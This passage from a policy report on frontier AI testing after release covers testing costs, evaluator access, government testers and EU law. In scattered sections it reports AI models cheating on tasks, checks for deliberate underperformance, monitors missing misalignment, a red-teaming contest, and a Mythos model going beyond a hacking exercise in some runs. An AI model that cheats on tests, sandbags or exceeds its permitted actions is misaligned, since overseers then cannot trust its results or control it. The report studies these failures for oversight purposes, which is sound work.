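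On 12 October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) concluded that risks were now emerging during development and that several safety practices had fallen behind. AISI wants to develop better practices with companies, which could later inform formal standards, but it is not seeking to impose requirements. In November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) went further, listing ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including weak controls on training and internal use and weak safeguards for irreversible releases.

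### Whether later checks excuse a weak gate

A company in a hurry could use the promise of later tests to justify weak checks before release. Releasing the model brings in customers at once, while the later tests need staff who could be working on the company's next model. If those tests find a problem, the company would lose more by withdrawing the model than it would have by delaying the release.

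In the illustration, the expected loss is 1 if the company keeps its promise to find and withdraw a dangerous hosted model within 20 days. If it never runs the check and the model stays in use for three years, the loss is about 55, the same as for open weights. If the company is equally likely to keep or break its promise, the expected loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 55 = 28. A promise that the company may not keep is therefore a poor substitute for a stricter gate.

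But a company that presents its release gate as final also misleads people. Tests before release can't account for better scaffolds, more computing power or later updates, and the system's refusals may change too. SecureBio now regularly tests models from ten developers with 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that most scores barely changed between 6 October and 5 November 2026, but in early November one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. This change probably helped legitimate users, but a reader of the model's launch document would not have known about it.

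Stricter requirements for release and later tests can support each other. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a report by AI governance researchers, treats tests before release as a way to set the conditions of release and to design safeguards and keep improving them. A company could, for instance, give a new hacking tool to a few hundred verified customers and widen access only after a second round of tests, which would give it a reason to keep its promise to test again.

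A company should therefore make a gate less strict because of a later check only when the harm would build up gradually and the company could still stop it. It should also publish the date of the check, what result would count as a failure and how it would respond. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later check could have justified a less strict gate for the hosted service, but not for the weights.

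## What repeated testing costs

A company or government that promises to retest a model has to pay for computing, test tasks, comparisons with human experts, staff and secure facilities. Some of these are mainly upfront costs, while others recur with every retest.

### One-time and recurring costs

| Cost | Mainly at the start | At every retest |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Trial runs to choose a scaffold and a token budget | Tokens for every attempt, and often for a second model that grades the results |
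| Test tasks | Writing and checking the tasks | Nothing, until models outgrow the tasks or learn the answers |
| Human comparison | Timing experts on each task | New participants, if the study measures how much a model helps people |
| Staff | Building the test software | Setting up the model, fixing faults and reviewing results |
| Secure facilities | Building isolated networks | Maintenance, live monitoring and security checks |

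The cost of computing depends mostly on how long the model works. In its hacking tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never as much as $60. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, the best run by Anthropic's Opus 4.6 used a 100-million-token budget, cost about $80 and took around 10 hours, according to Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*

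Some runs are far longer. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, a model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines almost perfectly in 14 hours, for $251. A single run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI now limits each attempt to 10 billion tokens and seven days.

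Grading can cost more than the attempts. PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $8,000 in attempts and $1,320 in grading, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). With a stronger grading model, grading would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 for all 20.

Writing the tasks takes a lot of work. AISI spent thousands of staff hours on its first sets of tests. Testers also have to check that a task measures what it should. Hugging Face notes that in one customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks as originally written.

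Testers then need to know how hard each task is for a person. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of its tasks. For RE-Bench, its test of AI research skills, experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each. AISI has timed experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks. For the rest, it uses expert estimates, which may be too high or too low. Testers can reuse these times for later models, but a study of how much a model helps novices in a laboratory needs new participants for each model.

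Secure facilities need regular checking. AISI used AI models to look for weaknesses in its own test platform. One model used less than £150 in tokens to find a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data, and the whole project used less than £1,000. But AISI's most experienced engineers had to separate the important reports from the noise, which took far more time than expected from the initial setup.

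### A sample budget

Suppose a tester runs 78 hacking tasks, the number in AISI's recent analysis, ten times each. At $10 a run, one test of one model costs 78 × 10 × $10 = $7,800. Testing 12 models every month would take 144 tests a year and cost about $1.1 million, excluding staff costs. The table compares this with other tests, assuming every run costs the amount shown.

| Test | Runs per model | Price per run | One model, once | 12 models, monthly for a year |
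|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 hacking tasks | 780 | $10 | $7,800 | $1.1 million |
| The same, with tokens at five times the price | 780 | $50 | $39,000 | $5.6 million |
| The Last Ones | 10 | $80 | $800 | $0.1 million |
| MirrorCode, 30 tasks tried three times | 90 | $251 | $22,600 | $3.3 million |

The $10 average comes from a subset of AISI's tasks and from models released up to November 2025, so someone testing models today could pay more. The second row is realistic for some models, since, according to Bowley, Anthropic charges five times as much per token for Mythos as for Opus 4.6.

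*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. The cost of testing may not fall with it, because a tester who wants to know what attackers can do has to pay for the newest models and raise the token budget as attackers' tokens get cheaper.

A large developer could easily afford the testing in the first row. Monthly tests of one model would cost about $94,000 a year, less than 0.2% of the $50 million to $100 million that Hugging Face says it costs to train a frontier model. Outsiders have much less to spend. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on nine benchmarks, and eight repeats would have cost about $320,000. In June 2025, a small group that measures hacking ability had to leave out some models because it couldn't afford to test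 them (Peters 2025, *extending cyber task horizons*).

### Why testers fall behind

Even a tester with enough money for tokens may not have enough staff to run the evaluations. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes what one evaluation involves. Staff set up access to the model, choose a scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, and run each test task six times. These 1,000 or so runs could in theory take about a day, but the evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

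METR warns that its limited capacity can delay a measurement or make it skip a model. When it updated its results in May 2026, it had no figures for Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

At METR's pace, the 144 tests in the sample budget would take 144 to 288 weeks, or a year's work for three to six teams. If each team had four people earning $195,000 a year, salaries would cost $2.3 million to $4.7 million, or two to four times as much as the tokens. That salary is roughly the most that AISI pays anyone below its senior leaders, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The real cost could be lower because repeating a test on an unchanged model would need less preparation, but people would still have to review the runs.

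AISI, one of the largest government testers, has about 100 employees and studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, or about 15 a year. However, it studied many of them in much greater depth than a monthly retest would involve.

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had only days to examine a model before release, down from weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. More money would not help them much, because they can't run more tests in the time they have.

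### Ways to reduce the cost

A tester can screen models cheaply and save the full test for those that need it. In the sample budget, trying each task once a month instead of ten times would cost about $112,000 a year. Two full tests of every model would add $187,000, bringing the total to about $300,000 instead of $1.1 million. But if a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, a single attempt has a 90% chance of missing this, and even ten attempts have a 35% chance.

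Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the computing for some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 by using fewer tasks, while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, the best reduction is only a factor of about 2 to 3.5. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) achieved this by keeping only the tasks that earlier agents had solved 30% to 70% of the time. This preserved the ranking of agents but predicted their scores poorly when the scaffold changed. That makes the method poorly suited to safety tests, which usually compare a score with a fixed danger level. It also discards the hardest tasks, where a new dangerous ability might first appear.

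Another approach is to stop repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, 2026) reports an 80% reduction in the cost of one set of tests from accepting a margin of uncertainty 2.5 points wide. That is precise enough for a model far below the danger level, but perhaps not for one a single point below it. AISI's stopping tool made large savings in trials, but these used public benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and writing. *Knowing When to Stop* describes a typical trial as 200 questions repeated ten times, and a plan with fewer repeats has fewer to cut.

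Testers can also end a single run early. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained software on the records of earlier agents to predict, after each step, whether a run would succeed. Once the prediction was confident enough, the software stopped the run and recorded the predicted result. This eliminated 13% to 26% of steps on three benchmarks, and 89% to 97% of the predictions were correct. Agents' overall scores changed by only one or two points on average. However, the predictions are based on how older agents performed. If a new model can recover from a mistake that they could not, the software may stop the run before the recovery, and the retest would miss the improvement it is meant to find.

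Forecasting could save the most on long tasks. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those figures, so success would rise by an average of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. A tester could measure success at 2 million and 4 million tokens and assume the same gain for each further doubling, using at most 8% as many tokens per run as the full test. But a small error in the measured gain would add up over the doublings. If the tester measured a gain of 3.4 points instead of 5.4, the forecast would be 21% instead of 30%. AISI is developing such methods but lists their reliability as an open question.

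Finally, a developer can retest only what has changed. If it replaces a filter, it can rerun the tests of its safeguards and skip those of the model's biological knowledge. This can miss problems that arise when changes interact, as they did in the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

Screening followed by full tests is the safest of these methods for dangerous abilities, provided the tester still runs some full tests on a fixed schedule. The other methods save money by assuming that a new model will behave much like earlier ones, so they are better suited to tracking trends.

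### How tests wear out

A test becomes saturated when models solve nearly all of it. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. A stronger model could only equal that result, so retesting on those tasks could not detect any improvement. AISI keeps the low limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. METR has a similar problem and considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

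Leakage has the opposite effect, because a model that memorised a task or its solution during training can score higher without any gain in ability. MirrorCode is vulnerable because it uses open-source programs that were probably in models' training data. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no signs of having memorised and failed to rebuild others that they did seem to have memorised. It concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them. It also keeps three of the 25 programs private.

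Repeated testing exposes the tasks more often, because the tester has to send them to the company that runs the model each time. METR therefore uses outside hosts for open-weight models only if they agree not to keep any data from its private tasks.

Replacing worn-out tasks can cost more than running them. A client asked EquiStamp, a testing company, for a harder hacking benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that the company would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each flaw, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, about as much as a year of computing in the sample budget, and each would lose much of its value as a test once someone published it.

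AI may make new tests cheaper to write. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses how AI can speed up the work. But someone still has to check the tasks and time human experts on them, and both cost more as tasks get longer.

### Who could pay

Developers have the most money and the easiest access to their own models. But an external evaluator who depends on a developer for income may hesitate to publish a bad result. Evaluators can also depend on developers for access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on companies' "good side" because the companies give them access voluntarily.

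Governments can fund testers that are independent of developers, but the testers' budgets vary greatly. AISI has received £360 million from the government, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times. In October 2026, the UK government's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI.

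Public funding doesn't protect a tester from political pressure or guarantee it access to models. In September 2026, the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Staff can also have conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining.

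Governments and developers can also share the cost. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, much of it in credits for using their models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). This support creates no direct conflict of interest, because the lab will develop defences against disease. But a body that tested the companies' models and was funded the same way would rely on those companies for up to two-thirds of its resources.

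Philanthropic donors can support work that neither companies nor governments want to fund. METR, a nonprofit, helped pay for MirrorCode through a grant to Epoch AI. But donors may have their own views about AI or investments in it, and a two-year grant is too short to cover testing a model that people may use for five years.

A public body could charge developers a levy for each widely used model and choose the testers itself. Computing and salaries in the sample budget come to between $3.5 million and $5.8 million a year, or roughly $290,000 to $480,000 per model. Of the four sources of money, a levy offers the best combination of steady funding and independence from developers, as long as they can't withhold payment after a bad result. But it would need a law, and it would be hard to collect from a foreign company that publishes open weights and earns little in the country. A fixed fee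 could also burden small developers, so the body might charge according to revenue.

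## Who may test a released model, and with what access

An external evaluator's access limits which claims it can check. Anyone can pay to use a public model and test it, but many safety claims concern things that customers never see, such as what the model does without its filters or how often it fails in real use. The developer usually decides who gets the access needed to check these claims, and for how long.

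### What each level of access can show

| Access | What the evaluator receives | A claim it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid use | The deployed system, as customers get it | The public model refuses dangerous requests |
| A version without safeguards | The model with refusals and filters off | The model can't carry out a certain attack |
| Fine-tuning | A way to train the model further | Users can't easily train away the refusals |
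| Visible reasoning | The model's full written reasoning | The model did not hold back on a test |
| Usage records | Samples or counts from real traffic | A failure occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations |
| Internal documents | Unpublished results and safety arguments | The company's evidence supports its decision |

With ordinary access, an evaluator tests the model with the same instructions, filters and routing that customers get. This is enough for cheap daily checks that detect a change. Its main weakness is that refusals hide what the model can do. Suppose an evaluator gives a public model 100 dangerous tasks, and the model refuses 95 and completes 2 of the other 5. The evaluator has learned a lot about the safeguards, but the model's true success rate when it attempts a task could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. With a version that never refuses, all 100 tasks would count, and 40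 successes would put the rate between about 30% and 50%.

AISI had this deeper access in the hacking test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted against real people. The safeguards against cyberattack were off, and the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The result shows what the model may attempt without those safeguards, but not how often customers would encounter such behaviour, because Anthropic's general-release models have the safeguards on.

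An outside evaluator can fine-tune a closed model only through the developer's training service, which may reject the data an attacker would use. Outsiders therefore can't fully check a claim that the model would resist harmful training, for instance by someone who had stolen its weights.

Being able to read a model's reasoning helps an evaluator judge whether a low score is genuine. In November 2025, METR read the full reasoning from 81 runs of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found no sign that the model had considered doing badly on purpose. METR used software for part of the search, and it could have missed some signs, since it had caught only 79% of artificial examples in an earlier trial.

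An evaluator can catch some cheating from a model's actions alone. METR confirmed 14 cases among 385 runs, and counting them as failures lowered the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. AISI searches both reasoning and actions for cheating, and treats its count as a minimum because its search software may miss cases.

Only the developer has the records of real use on its service. An evaluator that could draw its own random sample of those records could check both the sampling and the grading behind a published failure rate. If the developer draws the sample, the evaluator can check only the grading. A request from outside can also help the developer find more problems itself, as when Anthropic found a fourth hacking incident while gathering transcripts for METR.

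Internal documents let an evaluator compare a company's public argument with the evidence behind it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts. METR (2026) could also read five passages redacted from the public version of Anthropic's later report on Opus 4.6, and judge whether Anthropic had good reason to redact them.

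A developer can give testers written assurances instead of documents, which takes less effort. OpenAI told METR that it had not directly trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any techniques known to improve the model's performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. If one later proved false, METR would know which of its conclusions to reconsider.

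### Why access shrinks after launch

A public launch gives everyone ordinary access to a model, but outside evaluators can lose deeper access, such as access to a version without refusals. Before launch, the developer wants outside results for its release decision and safety document. Afterwards, its staff and the evaluators move on to the next model. The version without refusals also costs money to keep running and is attractive to thieves. Many evaluations are one-time projects. For example, METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks.

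The developer may later withdraw the model altogether. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, although Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. After the Bedrock listing ended, anyone who wanted to check an old result would have needed Anthropic's help.

Many reasons to retest a model arise only after launch, such as better scaffolds, cheaper tokens and updates. An evaluator with ordinary access can study these as long as the model doesn't refuse the task. The model will usually refuse the most dangerous tasks, so retesting those requires deeper access, which the evaluator loses just as the first result starts to go out of date.

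### Terms of service and protection for testers

Terms of service can limit testing even through ordinary access. Six of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Only Cohere's explicitly bar benchmarking, along with use for competitive purposes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI prohibit using their services to compete with them, and a company might apply that clause to a tester. Abraham and Bucknall found neither kind of restriction in the terms of Meta, DeepSeek or AI21.

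The distinction matters because a university that publishes safety scores is not obviously competing with anyone. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under a clause of this kind, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is a direct rival, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an independent researcher. Such clauses may have a greater effect on researchers who can't afford a lawyer and decide not to test.

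Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the developer within a set period. Copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblower law already contain similar protections.

A safe harbour would need to cover account bans as well as lawsuits. A safety test can look just like misuse, since both may involve hundreds of requests for help with an attack, and a ban stops the work immediately. But attackers could abuse a complete exemption from bans by claiming to be researchers. A sensible rule would let registered testers use marked accounts and appeal bans quickly, while still letting the developer block any request that posed an immediate danger.

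The non-commercial condition may be too strict, because it could exclude companies that test models for a living, including some of the most experienced. Requiring testers to publish their method and disclose who paid for the test would address the conflict of interest more directly.

### Private evaluators under contract

METR's agreement with OpenAI for testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how much control a developer can keep over what testers publish. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR could freely publish anything based only on access the public also had, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

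METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review was a check for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions because of it. METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The warning seems right, because a company that respects an informal understanding when the result is reassuring might break it when the result threatens a launch.

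METR had broader access in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a one-month pilot study of AI agents used inside the companies. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The four competitors therefore let METR tell readers whether redactions affected its conclusions.

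#### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody had noticed. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

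The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

Anthropic had rated the risk low as of July 2026, and Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They placed less weight on the safeguards and the training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

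Someone who read only the public report would therefore have thought too well of the monitoring. METR's reason for agreeing also limits how long its agreement will hold. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't do enough, a more capable model or a much better scaffold calls for a new review.

#### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require some redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

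METR published its first results under the new approach on 5 November, including its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company that could veto publication would have had a reason to suppress that finding.

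The other was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that the redactions mattered, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

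Anthropic had redacted nothing from the October review, for which METR read a single report. Deeper access gives an evaluator better evidence for its conclusions, but more of that evidence may be hidden from readers. This matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to weigh it. Other experts, who might have interpreted it differently, did not see it.

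Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies. An auditor normally checks specific claims against an accepted standard. Companies don't yet make standardised claims about the danger that people lose control of AI, and researchers have no settled methods for testing such claims. Cotra thinks standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on the private judgement of a few evaluators.

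Anthropic replies that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. That is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack or a training method, but a weaker reason to withhold failure rates or descriptions of what the monitors missed, because outsiders need these to check the conclusion.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also learn from conversations with a company's staff. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

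The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

An outsider can't settle the dispute from these two accounts. A company needs rules about confidential information, and a researcher could break them while helping an evaluator. But whichever side is right, employees who are unsure what they are allowed to share may now tell evaluators less. An access agreement could name the staff who may speak to an evaluator, list what they may share, and appoint someone outside their chain of command to decide doubtful cases.

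### Government testers

The voluntary US framework of August 2026 covers tests of models' hacking abilities before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It therefore gives agencies no right to test a model again after release, though CAISI's separate agreements with developers do cover such testing.

A government can also interfere with another government's access. In September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before AISI did (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, City AM). A senior official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with allies.

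Anthropic appears to have complied, since it did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. AISI could not buy ordinary access either, because Anthropic initially offered the model only to American organisations. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. AISI later tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. The American concern had some basis, because a model that finds unknown software flaws gives an advantage to whoever uses it first. But the delay removed an independent check during the weeks when Mythos 5.1 was new. AISI had no agreement it could enforce, because its access was voluntary.

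Government testers can be vulnerable to pressure at home too. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A tester in that position may find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses the government or a company it favours.

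### Public trackers

A public tracker runs the same tests on many models and publishes the scores. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat on their tasks. The table shows some of its results across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
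| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The two Google models are almost 55 points apart, so a developer's reputation is a poor guide to any particular model. A tracker can also repeat its tests after an update and show the change to everyone at once, including customers who wouldn't read a long safety report.

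However, 25 scenarios cover only a small part of what agents do. A model that recognises the tests may behave differently in real use, and developers can train their models to do well on a popular tracker. Outsiders also can't tell from a score why a model cheated. A tracker is therefore useful for comparing public models and detecting changes, but it can't replace evaluators who see a model's reasoning or its real traffic.

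Public testing can also involve many people. In spring 2025, Gray Swan and AISI ran a month-long contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave (Gray Swan, 2025). About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. The prizes totaled $171,800, less than $3 per success, and a small team of paid experts could not try so many approaches for that price. But the participants chose their own attacks, so the 3.4% doesn't estimate how often the models fail in normal use.

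### What standing access would need

Standing access would let an approved evaluator return to a model without negotiating each time. EU rules require some access, but elsewhere standing access would mostly depend on contracts. Testers don't all need the same access, so a developer could offer ordinary use with legal protection to any registered tester, a version without safeguards to a few vetted organisations, and usage records and internal documents to one or two teams working inside the company.

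The agreement should last at least as long as the model is available to the public. The developer wouldn't have to run a version without refusals continuously, provided it could restore one within a few days. It should also keep a copy of the model after withdrawing it, so that investigators can examine incidents discovered later.

Evaluators also need to know what has changed. METR received what became the final version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 7 November 2025. Five days later, it learned that a bug might have affected its results and that it should ideally repeat the tests, two days before it sent OpenAI a preliminary report. After launch, a developer may have no duty to give such a warning. A standing agreement could require notice of every change to the weights, filters, tools or routing, with an identifier for the version in use. For small edits to the instructions, a weekly list would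 be enough.

Evaluators should have the right to publish their conclusions as well as scores. A company could have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to point out confidential details and fix dangerous flaws, but publication should not require its approval. At a minimum, evaluators should include statements about redactions like METR's. A second evaluator with the same access could also report whether it agrees with the first, which would partly answer Cotra's objection without making the evidence public.

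Finally, deeper access creates security risks on both sides. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. All four hacking incidents that Anthropic found in its own records occurred in tests built by one outside partner. The partner told Claude that it had no internet access, but a faulty setup connected it to the internet.

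Evaluators also need to keep their test tasks private. OpenAI let METR see GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning only through a connection that did not guarantee deletion of the data, which could expose those tasks. Testing in a government facility would keep the tasks from the developer, but moving the weights there would create another opportunity for theft. In most cases it is safer to test on the developer's own computers, under a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the tasks or training on them.

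## What the law requires after release

Developers can change their own rules for retesting models, as Anthropic has done, but not their legal duties. As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 impose duties on developers after release. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties on 1 January 2027. The US federal scheme for testing models' hacking abilities before release is voluntary, so it adds none.

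| Law | Developers covered | What starts a duty after release | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | A continuing risk or a serious incident | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | A substantially modified model, internal use or a critical safety incident | The state attorney general |
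| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of similarly advanced models, with extra duties above a revenue limit | Much the same as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the state attorney general |

An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. The European threshold is a tenth of the Californian one, so the AI Act can cover a model that SB 53 does not.

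### Binding duties under the AI Act

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties of a provider, the company that develops a model and offers it in the EU under its own name. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including simulated attacks. It must also assess and reduce risks from the model's development, release and use. It must report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model from theft. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a company from these duties.

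These duties continue after release, but the Act doesn't set an interval for repeating an evaluation or list the changes that require a new one. A company could therefore accept that it has to keep assessing a model's risks but argue that its original tests are still good enough.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The oldest models, whose release tests are likely to be the most out of date, therefore have the longest grace period.

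The Commission can now evaluate a model itself, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would do little about open weights that people had already downloaded.

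So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

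### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice turns these general duties into specific steps. A company can follow it to show that it complies with the Act, or persuade the Commission that another method is adequate. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* deals with severe risks. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that this chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

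Companies that sign the Code commit to running lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose and justify. A company might test every month, or whenever it gives the model new tools or a larger computing budget. It also has to monitor the model from release until withdrawal. Suggested methods include collecting user complaints, paying people who find flaws, and watching software repositories and public forums.

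Before release, the company writes a Model Report, which explains to the AI Office why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been materially undermined. The Code gives several examples:

- Further training, new tools or more test-time compute have materially changed what the model can do.
- People are using the model in materially different ways or have built it into different systems.
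- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Better test methods suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong.

An update requires a full new risk assessment, though the company can reuse earlier parts that are still valid. If the company deliberately makes a material change to the model, it must finish the assessment before customers receive the new version. This would apply to an update that improved hacking ability as much as the later version of Mythos Preview did. When an update has another cause, the deadline is "a reasonable amount of time". The company must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

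External evaluators often lose deeper access to a model after its launch. The Code requires a company to give an "adequate number" of them free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not train on their tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions. It also can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days.

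The access rule exempts models that count as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the company has already assessed. The Code also doesn't say how many evaluators are adequate, so a company could give access to very few and claim to comply.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

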